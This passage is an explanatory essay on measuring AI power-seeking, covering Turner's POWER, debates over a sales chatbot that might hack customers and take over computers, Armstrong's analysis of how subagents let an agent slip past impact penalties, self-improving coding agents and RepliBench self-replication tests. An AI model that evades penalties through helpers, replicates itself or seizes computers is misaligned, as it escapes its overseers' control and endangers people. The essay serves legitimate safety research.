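In forum discussions in 2021, Turner and a commenter called Ofer debated whether POWER matches the ordinary meaning of power. One of their examples came from Rohin Shah, a co-author of the POWER paper. A student can go straight to college or take a gap year first. Nearly all careers require college, but the gap year also keeps a few others open, so it gives a very patient student higher POWER. Ofer objected that people who choose wisely don't become less powerful when they pay their tuition. Turner replied that the result depends on patience, since a less patient student gains POWER from college by reaching most careers sooner. The patient student still loses POWER by going to college, just as the agent does by picking up the tool.

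Ofer then imagined that the student describes every action in a blog that nobody reads, and that the modeler includes the blog in the state. Turner quotes the argument in his reply, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. Because the blog records every action, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state. The model becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and if every state has an independent reward, POWER is the same in every state the agent could reach at a given step.

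Suppose the left move in the three-step tree now shuts the agent down, so its later choices have no effect, while the right move leads to four different outcomes. The log, if there is one, still records the agent's choices after shutdown.

| Model | POWER after shutdown | POWER if kept running |
|---|---|---|
| No log | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Log, with an independent reward for every leaf | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Log, with rewards that ignore it | 1/2 | 4/5 |

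In the second row, "shut down after choosing A, then B" and "shut down after choosing B, then A" are different leaves with separate rewards, so being shut down appears to be as good as running. Empowerment has the same weakness. If the maze kept a record of every attempted step, all 3,125 five-step sequences would count as different, and the agent would have 11.6 bits of empowerment both in a dead end and on open floor.

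Turner objected that such a log is supernatural. An ordinary security camera stops recording an agent's choices once the agent is dead, so the usual reasons to avoid death would still apply. Ofer answered that the agent might still be making choices while its motors were shut in a box, unable to affect anything outside. He also argued that a detailed enough model contains a log anyway. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, past actions can be worked out from the position of every atom, except where two actions change the world in exactly the same way.

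Turner's better reply concerns the third row. If the goals were about the world before anyone added the log, translating them into the larger model gives rewards that don't depend on the log, so POWER stays the same. The problem comes from combining the log with goals that depend on every entry. Ofer suggested giving simpler goals more weight, since designers are more likely to build them into a real system. Turner agreed that the formula allows this but wasn't sure it would help, because some simple goals also refer to the log. How simple a goal is depends on the language used to describe it, so the modeler's choice of language would still influence the result.

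### Who chooses the model

In *MDPs are not subjective*, the version of the post on his website, Turner argues that the MDP is fixed by how a system encodes its observations and actions, together with how its environment behaves. He had previously believed that the theorems depended on subjective modeling decisions. As an example, he considers the false claim that the ghost in Pac-Man leads to "5 googolplex" different final states instead of one. If this were true, and goals could assign different values to those states, optimal policies would tend to die immediately. Anyone who knows how the system encodes its screens can check that the claim is false.

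A reader replied that this only moves the subjective choice to the encoding. Suppose a designer gives Pac-Man three states: the start, death by ghost, and living happily ever after. Each move then leads to one final state with a POWER of 1/2, and staying alive no longer seeks power. Turner answered that he wanted to predict the behavior of agents people actually build. To do so, one should consider the encodings designers might use and the goals they would assign under each, then apply the theory. He thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice, but did not claim that it would.

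This is a good answer for an agent whose interface stays the same. It works less well for one that gains a web browser, a camera or an arm, because the upgrade also changes how its observations and actions are encoded. Turner's rule gives one MDP for the agent before the upgrade and another for the agent afterward. Each may be correct, but neither includes the upgrade itself, so somebody would have to build a larger model that covers both.

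### The chatbot that takes over the customer's computer

The sharpest disagreement was over a chatbot that tries to sell things. In the model, its state is the whole text of the conversation, including any messages it sends after the customer has closed the window. Ofer and Turner agreed that POWER is constant in this model when the rewards for each state are independent. But Ofer thought a capable enough chatbot might seek power by writing a message that hacks the customer, takes control of most computers on the internet and prevents anyone from interfering with its payments.

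Turner replied that nothing in the model can expand or restrict the chatbot's abilities. Its messages appear whatever happens in the world, and it can write the same ones before and after a takeover. The model has the same structure as a task in which an agent fills a series of empty slots with text. If most goals favored takeover in the chatbot's world, they would also favor particular strings in the slot-filling task, which is absurd. Ofer answered that he was talking about one goal, maximizing payments, rather than most goals. He also had in mind a state that recorded the position of every atom on Earth, in a world where people might notice the scheme and stop it.

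Suppose the chatbot sends two messages and can choose each from 100 possibilities. After any first message, including the one that carries out the takeover, it can reach 100 leaves, so its POWER is 100/101, or about 0.99. A chatbot that wants to maximize payments would still choose the takeover if it brings in the most money. So Turner is right that most goals over these leaves don't favor any particular message, and Ofer is right that the chatbot may be dangerous.

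Turner correctly replied to cases like this that POWER adapts once the model includes the ways an agent can gain resources or lose its influence. If the modeler describes only what happens in the world, then after an ordinary first message, the second can lead to just two outcomes, a sale or no sale, and POWER is 2/3. After the takeover, each of the 100 possible second messages leads to a different outcome, and POWER is 0.99, so the takeover now stands out as the way to gain power. Ofer agreed on the general point and expected POWER to track an agent's ability to influence its environment in models where the agent can lose that ability.

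To build this second model, however, the modeler had to know that one of the 100 messages was a takeover and what the chatbot could do afterward. Anyone who knows that already knows the chatbot is dangerous. POWER can be exactly right about both models, but an overseer can't use it to find out which one describes the real chatbot, and the overseer needs to know that to judge the danger. Once both models exist, comparing them is still useful for showing whether takeover helps with many goals or only a few. But this comparison is impossible for an upgrade that nobody has thought of, because nobody can build the second model.

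### Looking for resources instead of listing abilities

In a review of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's forum post about the theorems, John Wentworth proposed a way to depend less on the modeler's foresight. He praised the post's notion of power but criticized MDPs for treating the whole world as a single object with no parts. He would instead use a network of variables that influence one another. In a real-time strategy game, players can create and destroy any unit or building, given enough time and resources. So mostly just a few resource counts matter in the long run, and players who want to control anything far in the future will compete for those resources.

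More generally, Wentworth expects that only a few of the variables near an agent affect anything far away. Control over those few variables would then be a form of power. A modeler who found them would not need to list every ability an agent might acquire. If a chatbot seized a million computers by a method the modeler had not foreseen, the modeler would still see that it controlled them.

Turner welcomed the proposal, saying that his theorems allow conclusions about power-seeking if one knows certain facts about the structure of an MDP, but that people may not know those facts in the cases they care about. Wentworth offered his idea as a direction for research, without a formula. The idea suits gains in money, energy and hardware better than gains in skill, since an agent that learns to plan better may hold the same resources as before. It would also need a model detailed enough to show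 which variables have distant effects, and a new technology can change which ones do. For example, uranium had little effect on world affairs until people learned how to split its atoms.

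## Why copies and subagents are left out of the count

A program that takes over a million computers can run a copy of itself on each of them. The measures treat these copies as part of the original program's surroundings. A copy's future actions can still affect the original's score by changing what the original can expect to happen, but the other actions available to the copy affect the score only if the original can direct it. The same is true of any subagent, a separate decision-maker that an agent builds or starts, whether or not it is a copy.

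### A robot standing next to a button

Stuart Armstrong worked out what this means for attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of auxiliary goals. In the main example of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), a robot moves one square per turn on a grid and can handle objects in neighboring squares, including parts for building a second robot. Its task is to get a robot onto a blue button. An auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button, and the penalty depends on how well the original robot could obtain this reward.

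The original robot's best plan for the red button is to walk straight to it. Its discounted score from d steps away is γᵈ. It starts eight steps away, so its score is γ⁸, or 0.43 at γ = 0.9. Walking to the square next to the button would raise its score to 0.9, and a penalty on gains in ability would apply to that increase of 0.47.

Now suppose that the original robot, the builder, is still at its starting point, and a helper robot it has built is standing next to the red button. The helper could press the button in one step, so a score for the helper would be 0.9. The builder's own best plan is still to walk eight steps, so its score stays at 0.43 and the penalty does not register the helper's position.

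This depends on the helper not taking orders. If the builder could shout "go south" and the helper would obey, shouting would be the builder's best plan, and its score would be 0.9. As Armstrong puts it, if the builder totally controls the helper, the helper's actions are really the builder's.

Armstrong also gives the general formulas. Let π be the builder's policy, ρ the helper's policy and v(π, ρ) the expected reward they produce together. Let σ(π) be what the helper will in fact do if the builder follows π. Then:

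builder's score = max over π of v(π, σ(π))

pair's score = max over π and ρ of v(π, ρ)

The pair's score cannot be lower than the builder's, because the second formula lets both policies vary freely. Here the pair's score is 0.9, and the builder's score, which AUP uses, is 0.43.

The builder's score does reflect what the helper will do anyway. If the helper's route to the blue button runs over the red one, the builder only has to wait for the helper to press the red button, so the builder's score rises as the helper approaches, and the penalty rises with it. But the measure ignores what else the helper could do, which is a serious omission because power includes unused abilities.

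The omission can be large. In another of Armstrong's grids, certain squares give a robot the permanent ability to teleport anywhere. A helper can gain this ability without changing the builder's score.

### Why the penalty registers losses better than gains

How much a penalty misses depends on what it compares the present state with. AUP compares each action with doing nothing for one step. A penalty can instead compare the present state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing from the start. It can also respond to gains in ability, losses or both. The table, based on Armstrong's summary, shows whether he thinks each kind of penalty still restrains an agent that has a helper.

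| What the penalty responds to | Compared with one idle step | Compared with idling from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | No | Yes |
| Losses in the agent's own ability | No | Yes |
| Gains in the agent's own ability | No | Mostly not |

Every entry in the middle column is "no" because the actual state and the comparison state are by definition the same on any step when the builder is idle. The penalty on that step is therefore zero, whatever the helper is doing.

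Losses and gains differ in the last column because the pair is always at least as able as the builder. A penalty that keeps the builder's ability above some level therefore keeps the pair's above it too, but the pair's ability can still exceed a limit placed on the builder's.

Armstrong illustrates the floor with a grid where the two robots have only one set of legs between them. The builder is 15 steps from the red button, so its score is γ¹⁵, or 0.21 at γ = 0.9. If it gives its legs to a helper that ignores orders and stays away from the button, the builder can no longer get either robot there, so its score falls to zero and the penalty counts the whole loss. If the helper takes orders, the builder loses little, because it can still send the helper to the button.

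The builder's score is a maximum over its policies, so it is at least as high as the reward the two robots will actually produce. A penalty on gains therefore still limits what happens to the red button, even though it no longer limits the robots' ability to press it. Armstrong describes this as a change from forbidding a power to forbidding its use.

AUP penalizes both gains and losses, but its purpose is to stop an agent from becoming powerful, and the penalty on gains mostly fails when the agent can create subagents. Armstrong therefore thinks that subagents undermine the spirit of AUP more than that of relative reachability, a related method from Krakovna and colleagues that penalizes an agent only for losing the ability to reach states. Turner agreed about the practical difference but noted that the two methods have the same formal problem.

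Armstrong's general diagnosis, which doesn't involve helpers, is that any penalty based on what an agent could do in the future will change if the agent restricts its own future choices. For example, a robot that can't turn while walking can pass right beside the red button without becoming any more able to press it.

For a robot on its own, the lower score seems correct, since a robot that really can't turn is less able. The lower score is a problem when the restriction applies to only one member of a group. A builder that can't direct its helper has given up some choices, so its score drops, even though the two robots together can do more than the builder could before.

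### What a boulder could have done

Armstrong objects to the obvious remedy, adding the helper's ability to the builder's, because someone would first have to say what counts as a subagent and what its possible policies are. The helper might be a robot that only goes straight ahead, or even a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes little sense to ask how soon the boulder could reach the button if it decided to go south. But a program fixes the robot's path just as the laws of physics fix the boulder's, so it is hard to say why only the robot "could" have turned.

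One possible way to distinguish a robot from a boulder is that the robot has a program someone could replace without changing its body. This was the most generous rule for counting the doors a robot could open. It works for Armstrong's two examples, but a clockwork toy with gears cut for a single route falls somewhere between them. Under this rule, every laptop in the building also counts as able to do whatever the best possible software could do on it, so a robot that carried a laptop into the room would seem to have created a powerful agent.

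Another answer is to consider what the builder could have made the helper do. Armstrong notes that the builder could have programmed it to go south. This needs no test for agency, because the same reasoning applies to the boulder, which the builder could have pushed in a different direction. But the builder had this choice only before it finished the helper. Once the helper is running and takes no orders, the choice no longer adds to the builder's score.

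Another problem with counting other agents' abilities is that people are agents too. A commenter on Armstrong's post observed that AUP doesn't distinguish between humans and subagents. He concluded that if AUP dropped its comparison with inaction, the agent would have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. He expected robust measures to need specific facts about the agent's surroundings, much as people consider a child's age before blaming the parents for a broken vase. Turner replied that simple measures had already worked in complex environments, and that responsibility was the wrong thing to look for. Neither of them offered a way to distinguish a subagent from an inanimate object.

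### Turner's reply: measure the agent's ability at its own goal

Commenting on Armstrong's teleporting example, Turner called the problem the main open challenge in measuring impact. In 2020 he proposed a revised AUP in which the only auxiliary goal is the agent's own goal. He argued that an agent usually wants power in order to achieve its goal, so penalizing it for becoming better able to do so should remove its reason to seek power.

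The revision helps because a helper usually works toward its builder's goal. Suppose an agent that wants coins could collect ten alone, and then starts a helper that will collect ten more. The agent can now expect twenty coins, whether or not it can direct the helper. Its ability to get the red button pressed may be unchanged, so the original penalty would not count the helper, but a penalty based on coins would.

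Turner supported the proposal with an inequality. The agent maximizes its reward minus a penalty, and this total can never exceed the reward alone. The most reward the agent could earn is therefore an upper limit on its total after the penalty. A helper that kept the builder's ability to earn reward low would also keep this total low, and Turner asked why an agent would build one.

The revised formula also did better on the off-switch test, though that test had no second robot. It disabled the switch only when the penalty's weight λ was 0.125 or less, whereas an earlier version of AUP did so whenever λ was 1 or less.

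Turner conceded that the problem with idle steps remains. In the coin example, the penalty is zero on every step when the builder does nothing, although the helper may be collecting more and more. The penalty can therefore reflect the helper only while the builder is making it. Armstrong pointed out that even this may fail because, as in the off-switch test, an agent that pauses for a step can usually carry on afterward.

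Turner thought the problem was probably a design flaw rather than a fatal objection to AUP, because people had said before that the method had failed and he had later found solutions. He granted that none of his other improvements had fixed this problem, which he took as weak evidence that it was harder. Armstrong later repeated his diagnosis that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can change what the formula measures. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design would give an agent no incentive to do this.

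He has since added a notice to the proposal on his website, in which he calls it a misconception that reward functions specify a system's goals. He argues that rewards in training shape a system's behavior rather than define what it wants. If he is right, the formula may not describe trained systems well, but he does not discuss subagents in the notice.

### Counting the options of ten robots

Copies are the simplest kind of subagent to count. Suppose there are k robots, each choosing one of b actions at the same moment, and every combination of actions has a different result. Together they have

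bᵏ combinations, or k × log₂ b bits

Ten robots with four actions each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint combinations of actions, or 20 bits. If the original robot can't influence the nine copies, it still chooses among only its own four actions, or 2 bits, and making more copies raises only the joint count.

The original's count depends on how the nine copies respond to it.

| How the nine copies behave | Combinations the original can choose among | Bits |
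|---|---|---|
| Each follows a separate order | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| All follow one shared order | 16 | 4 |
| Each acts on its own | 4 | 2 |

In every row, someone who controlled all ten robots could choose among 1,048,576 combinations.

Even perfectly obedient copies may add little to the original's empowerment score. The score can't exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences the modeler lists, so to count the copies fully, the modeler has to list every set of separate orders as an action of the original. If the original can address only one copy per turn, it needs nine turns to instruct nine copies. An order such as "build a dam" also counts as a single option, although the copy may make thousands of skilled decisions in carrying it out.

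Copies that share the original's goal but act independently are harder to score. They may serve the original as well as obedient copies would, or better, because it spends no time giving orders, yet the original's own count is only 2 bits. With POWER, the score depends on whose goal varies. If only the original's goal varies, the copies keep pursuing the old one and may get in its way. If all ten get the same new goal, they amount to one agent with ten bodies. Varying all ten goals together seems right for a program whose operator could restart every copy with a new instruction, while varying one goal suits a copy whose own goal has changed.

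Copies can also do some of the original's thinking. In the world of 999 plans, an agent that can check nine plans gets an average result of 0.9. Ten copies that each check nine plans at random cover about 86 different ones between them. If they share their results and carry out the best plan, the average rises to about 0.99, while optimal POWER stays at 0.999. But if all ten copies use the same random numbers, they check the same nine plans, and the average stays at 0.9.

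The joint count can also exaggerate what a group can do when nobody chooses the combination. Suppose a door opens only if all ten robots press the same one of four buttons. Four of the 1,048,576 combinations open it, and a coordinator would pick one of them. Robots that choose at random without communicating would succeed about once in 262,144 attempts. Identical deterministic programs with identical inputs can produce only four combinations, but they would open the door every time because they always press the same button.

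When the copies' goals diverge, the joint count no longer describes anyone's power, because no copy can choose the combination alone and the copies would not agree on one. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related danger in teams that learn by trial and error. If training rewards only success at the task, power can become so concentrated that one failing or hostile member ruins every member's reward. The paper argues for explicitly discouraging this concentration during training, which can make a team more robust to failures, attacks and changes in its members' incentives.

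Suppose a task needs every robot to cooperate, and each robot has an independent 5 percent chance of turning against the others. A team of ten succeeds about 60 percent of the time and a team of twenty only about 36 percent, even though the joint count doubles from 20 bits to 40.

### POWER in a game with several players

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Jacob Stavrianos, with Turner as his mentor, extended POWER to games with several players. Each player receives a goal at random, possibly related to the others' goals, and then all players act at once. A player's POWER is

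E over the player's goals [max over the player's actions of expected reward]

The expected reward takes the other players' strategies as given. On a team project, for example, your POWER is high if your teammates will do whatever you ask and low if they will sabotage you.

Turner first considered defining power as what a player could enforce against everyone else's best efforts. He decided it was better to start from the other players' actual strategies, because they play the same role as the current state in a Markov decision process. A player's POWER therefore depends on what the others will do rather than what they could do. AUP treats the helper next to the red button the same way.

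Stavrianos's main theorem is about games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same constant. It proves that the players' total POWER is at least this constant, and equals it exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

A coin game shows why the total can be higher. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player can win by carrying on, and the second could win by switching to tails. Each has a POWER of 1, so the total is 2 even though the rewards sum to zero. If both choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can expect more than 0, so the total is 0. The total is higher in the first case because the second player makes the mistake of showing heads, which gives the first player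 the power to win.

When a reader asked about this, Stavrianos explained that improving your own play has no effect on your own POWER but lowers your opponents'. So this measure doesn't capture better thinking either, at least not in the POWER of the agent that does it. In a constant-sum game, an overseer could still notice an agent's improvement by watching everyone else's POWER fall. The same reader pointed out that computing anyone's POWER requires knowing the other players' strategies, which is a practical difficulty.

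Copies with a shared goal are the opposite extreme from a constant-sum game. Stavrianos suspected that when all players have identical rewards, their total POWER equals the total they would have if each could choose everyone's actions. This can't be true of every equilibrium. Suppose two copies each get a reward of 1 if both go right, 0.5 if both go left and 0 if they split up. If both go left, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 0.5 and the total is 1. If each could choose for both, the total would be 2. Even when the copies coordinate well, adding up their POWER counts the same success once for every copy.

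The definition also leaves out the advantage of committing first. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Turner remarked that a driver who is sure to tear off the steering wheel can force the other to swerve. That driver gains power by giving up options, which is another form of Armstrong's diagnosis. Turner found the problem intriguing but outside the scope of the work, which was about competition for resources. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), starts from the idea that agents with conflicting goals will eventually compete for power as they become more capable.

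### A human and an AI on a grid

In *Instrumental convergence*, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) compute POWER for two agents that act over many steps, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human first learns the best policy for each of many random goals while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze the human's policies and let the AI learn the best response to each, because they expect a powerful AI to learn so much faster than people that they would seem to it to stand still.

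Each agent's POWER is its average future reward over many pairs of goals, scaled as in the original definition. For the human, this is the reward from policies learned before the AI adapted, which are no longer the best. The human's score is therefore a version of POWER for a bounded agent.

On a grid of nine squares, when the human and the AI have identical goals, the human's POWER is 0.914 with the human in the center and the AI in a corner. It rises slightly to 0.921 when they swap places. The human can't give the AI orders, but the AI's freedom to move counts toward the human's POWER because the AI will use it for the same goal. The measure would treat copies that share a goal the same way, provided that the modeler varies the goal for all of them together.

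When the two agents' goals are independent, positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. On the small grid, the correlation between their POWER is about −0.5, and it rises to zero only when the correlation between their rewards is about 0.2.

Harris and Suo repeated the experiment with independent goals in a 31-square maze. They compared short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) with far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99), and let the agents pass through each other in only some runs.

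| Agents | Correlation if they can overlap | Correlation if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding overlap makes short-sighted agents slightly less opposed, because both lose POWER when they are next to each other and so prefer to keep apart. But it makes far-sighted agents more opposed, because the AI's POWER is highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human's POWER is very low there. This effect appeared abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9, which surprised Harris and Suo.

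Some of the conflict comes from the way Harris and Suo assign rewards. Each arrangement of the two agents has its own random reward, so every move by the AI changes what the human can earn, even when the agents can pass through each other. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, agents that can pass through each other would not affect each other, and the correlation would be zero. The case of the trapped human is better evidence of a real conflict, because there the AI physically limits where the human can go. They describe their results as examples rather than a systematic study.

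Neither extension lets the number of agents change. Stavrianos's game has a fixed list of players who each act once, and he and Turner only planned a version with many steps. In the maze, each state gives the positions of exactly two agents, so neither agent can increase its POWER by making a copy. Adding a third agent would raise the number of states from 961 (31 × 31) to 29,791 and require a new calculation.

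A modeler could include copies from the start as inactive robots whose actions have no effect until someone switches them on, just as a model can include a second arm before the robot builds it. Switching on a copy would then be an ordinary move. But the modeler would have to set the maximum number of copies in advance and decide whether each one adds to the original's POWER or has its own score. For a program that can run on any computer it reaches, that maximum depends on how many computers it can get into, which is one of the things an overseer would want to learn from the measure.

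## Measuring the capacity to improve and replicate directly

One can try to measure an agent's growth directly, by how good its successors turn out to be or how fast its copies multiply, instead of deciding in advance how many inactive copies to put in a model. Researchers have scored self-improving programs in this way, but mostly to help engineers choose which program to develop further, not to measure power.

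### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) sets the strictest test for a self-improvement. A Gödel machine is a program that starts with two parts. One part interacts with the world using any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, its utility function, the resources each computation uses and whatever its designers know about the environment. It looks for a new program and a proof that switching to that program now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

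Computation takes time here, unlike in the policy-modification model of Everitt and colleagues. Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left to run and earns 1 unit of reward per hour. Rewriting its code would take 10 hours, during which it would earn nothing, and would double its hourly reward afterward. It would earn 990 × 2 = 1,980 units with the rewrite and 1,000 without it, so the rewrite is worth 980 units. If only 15 hours remained, it would earn 5 × 2 = 10 units with the rewrite and 15 without it, so it should keep its current code. The rewrite has a value because the calculation compares two actual programs, neither of which needs to be optimal.

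If the machine leaves its code alone, it continues searching, so the utility of that choice includes any better rewrite the search would find later. Schmidhuber can therefore prove that each switch to new code is globally optimal, given the machine's axioms, resources and initial search method.

But the test doesn't count improvements that the machine can't prove. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so Schmidhuber grants that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore some good rewrites. A realistic machine must also ignore those whose proofs need more time or memory than it has, which in practice may be nearly all of them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that gets a new testing tool. The tool may help the agent in one setup and confuse it in another, and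 no proof settles beforehand which will happen.

### Trusting a successor one cannot predict

Part of the difficulty would remain even if proofs took little computation. An agent that could work out every choice its successor would make could make those choices itself. Fallenstein and Soares call reasoning about a smarter successor "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who said it was hard to write characters more intelligent than their author. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), they argue that the agent has to reason about its successor in general terms, as a person can be sure that a strong chess program will beat them without knowing which moves it will play. For example, an agent might reason that its successor will act only after proving that the action is good, and that whatever the successor proves is true, so the successor's actions will be good.

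An agent can't prove that whatever its successor proves is true if both use the same formal system. By Löb's theorem, the result behind the example of the $5 and $10 bills, a system that could prove that everything it proves is true could prove every statement, including the false ones. The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor would need a still weaker one for the next generation. Fallenstein and Soares discuss partial solutions but regard none as complete. A Gödel machine would seem to meet the same obstacle when a new program contains its own proof searcher, since the value of switching programs then depends on rewrites that the old searcher can't foresee.

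An agent that can improve itself may also have a practical reason not to. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that AI systems have the same incentive as people to avoid building more capable AI, because neither can reliably ensure that the new system will share its maker's goals. If so, an agent's capacity to improve itself could be much greater than its inclination to do so. An overseer would still want to know the capacity, since the inclination might change.

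### Testing changes instead of proving them

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with an experiment. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the resulting agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The system is more likely to pick agents that score well and have produced few new agents, but it can pick any agent, because a mediocre one may lead to a good one several steps later.

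After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The language models stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from changes to the code around them, such as better editing tools and handling of long inputs. Zhang and colleagues also found that the full system beat both a version in which the initial agent did all the modifying and one that always built on the latest agent.

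A measure based on optimal policies would show almost no change over these 80 rounds. The first agent could already run any command and write any program, so it could have built every tool that its descendants built. It was like Program 1 in the button example, but with far more actions available.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is also better at improving itself, since editing its own code is a coding task. This sounds reasonable, but an agent that is good at fixing other people's software might still make changes to itself that fail to improve it.

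### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption and proposed a different score. They borrow the biologist Julian Huxley's term "clade" for an agent together with all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected performance of the best member of its clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[max of U(a′) over all a′ in the clade of a]

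Here U is the share of tasks that an agent solves, and the average E covers the different ways the search could go from now on. (If the search picks its final agent by some other criterion, the performance of that agent replaces the maximum.) The search can't know this number in advance, so it pools the test results so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

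Suppose agent A has passed 5 of 10 tests and its two children have passed 5 and 4 of 10. Agent B has passed 4 of 10, but its two children have passed 6 and 7. B's clade, meaning B and its children, has therefore passed 17 of 30 tests, compared with 14 of 30 for A's. The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to modify A next, other things being equal, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to modify B.

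The Huxley-Gödel Machine also decides separately which agents to test. It gives more tests to agents that have done well, so they count for more in the pooled average and bring it closer to the maximum in the definition. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a batch of tasks straight away, even if the agent has just failed nine tasks in a row.

Wang and colleagues used the finished trees to check for a mismatch between performance and potential. For each agent, they found the success rate of its best descendant, excluding the agent itself, and correlated this with the score each method had used to choose agents. SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent, also relies on present performance.

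| Method | Correlation on 60 SWE-bench tasks | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

For this comparison, Wang and colleagues left the branch containing the best descendant out of the clade estimate, since including it would have made the prediction circular. The correlations in the table give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weights, the clade estimate's advantage shrinks on SWE-bench, where its correlation is 0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41 for the other two scores, but grows on Polyglot, where its correlation is 0.87. Each method also grew its own tree, so the three scores were tested on different agents. The evidence that present performance only weakly predicts later improvement therefore seems stronger than the evidence about how much better the clade estimate is.

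In a direct comparison, all three methods had a budget of 800 tests and began with an agent that solved 40 percent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. SICA, which ran into repeated errors after 360 tests, reached 50.0 percent (30 tasks), the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 percent (32 tasks) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7 percent (34 tasks). The Huxley-Gödel Machine led the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two tasks, but it used 517 processor-hours compared with 1,231. Some of this saving comes from running tests and modifications in parallel.

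A larger run on all 500 tasks gives better evidence that the method works. Over 8,000 tests, the success rate rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the final agent solved 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for the initial agent, so the gain didn't come only from fitting the original benchmark.

### What the descendant score depends on

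CMP comes closer than any option-based measure to measuring how far an agent could grow. Wang and colleagues point out that a broader version, which covers the whole archive, is a Q-value, the same kind of quantity as attainable utility. The state is the archive of agents, and an action is the choice of which one to modify, so the agent's own program is part of the state, which a standard MDP doesn't allow for. Unlike attainable utility in AUP, the score assumes the edits the agents would really make. If we assumed the best possible edits instead, any agent able to edit files could turn itself into the best program in one step, and all such agents would score the same.

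Because the score uses real edits, it depends on who or what makes them. In the SWE-bench runs, the language model GPT-5 wrote the modifications and the smaller GPT-5 mini did the tasks. A stronger model writing the modifications would probably change every agent's score, even though the agents' code would be the same. The score also depends on the rule that picks the next agent. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit and possibly improve the modification procedure itself. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem, so it is unclear where one generation ends and the next begins.

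The budget can change which lineage ranks higher. Suppose one lineage starts at 50 percent and gains 2 points with each modification, while another starts at 30 and gains 5. After five modifications each, the first leads 60 to 55, but after ten it trails 70 to 80. With no modifications left, CMP is the agent's present performance. An overseer who asks how much an agent can improve has to specify a time or a budget, much as calculating POWER requires a discount rate.

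Finally, measured improvement depends on the tasks chosen. If an agent's descendants became very good at finding passwords, its score on a benchmark of software repairs would not reflect this. One could average CMP over many kinds of task, as POWER averages over goals, but this would require a separate search for each kind. At 517 processor-hours per search, 100 kinds of task would take more than 50,000 processor-hours.

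Wang and colleagues prove that a search with access to the true CMP could do what a Gödel machine does. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that each modification uses one unit of it. These assumptions suit a laboratory that can reset its test environment better than a deployed program, which runs only once and whose operators may react to what it becomes.

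### Replication as a rate

The descendants in these experiments were stored in an archive, and the researchers provided the computers. A program that spread on its own would have to find computers itself. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), divides this ability into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running for long periods. Earlier tests had covered single steps, such as copying weights from one machine to another. AISI divided the four parts further into 20 task families, with 86 tasks in total.

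None of the five models in the original study posed a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded on many components and were improving rapidly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on its self-replication tests rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

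Such percentages need careful reading, because a system that succeeds in only about 7 percent of attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Replication also requires every step to work. If the four parts each succeeded 60 percent of the time, independently, the whole chain would succeed about 13 percent of the time. Even at that rate, a copy that could make 20 attempts before someone shut it down would leave 2.6 new copies on average.

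Whether a population of copies grows depends on the balance of gains and losses:

growth rate = (copies gained − copies lost) / (copies running × time)

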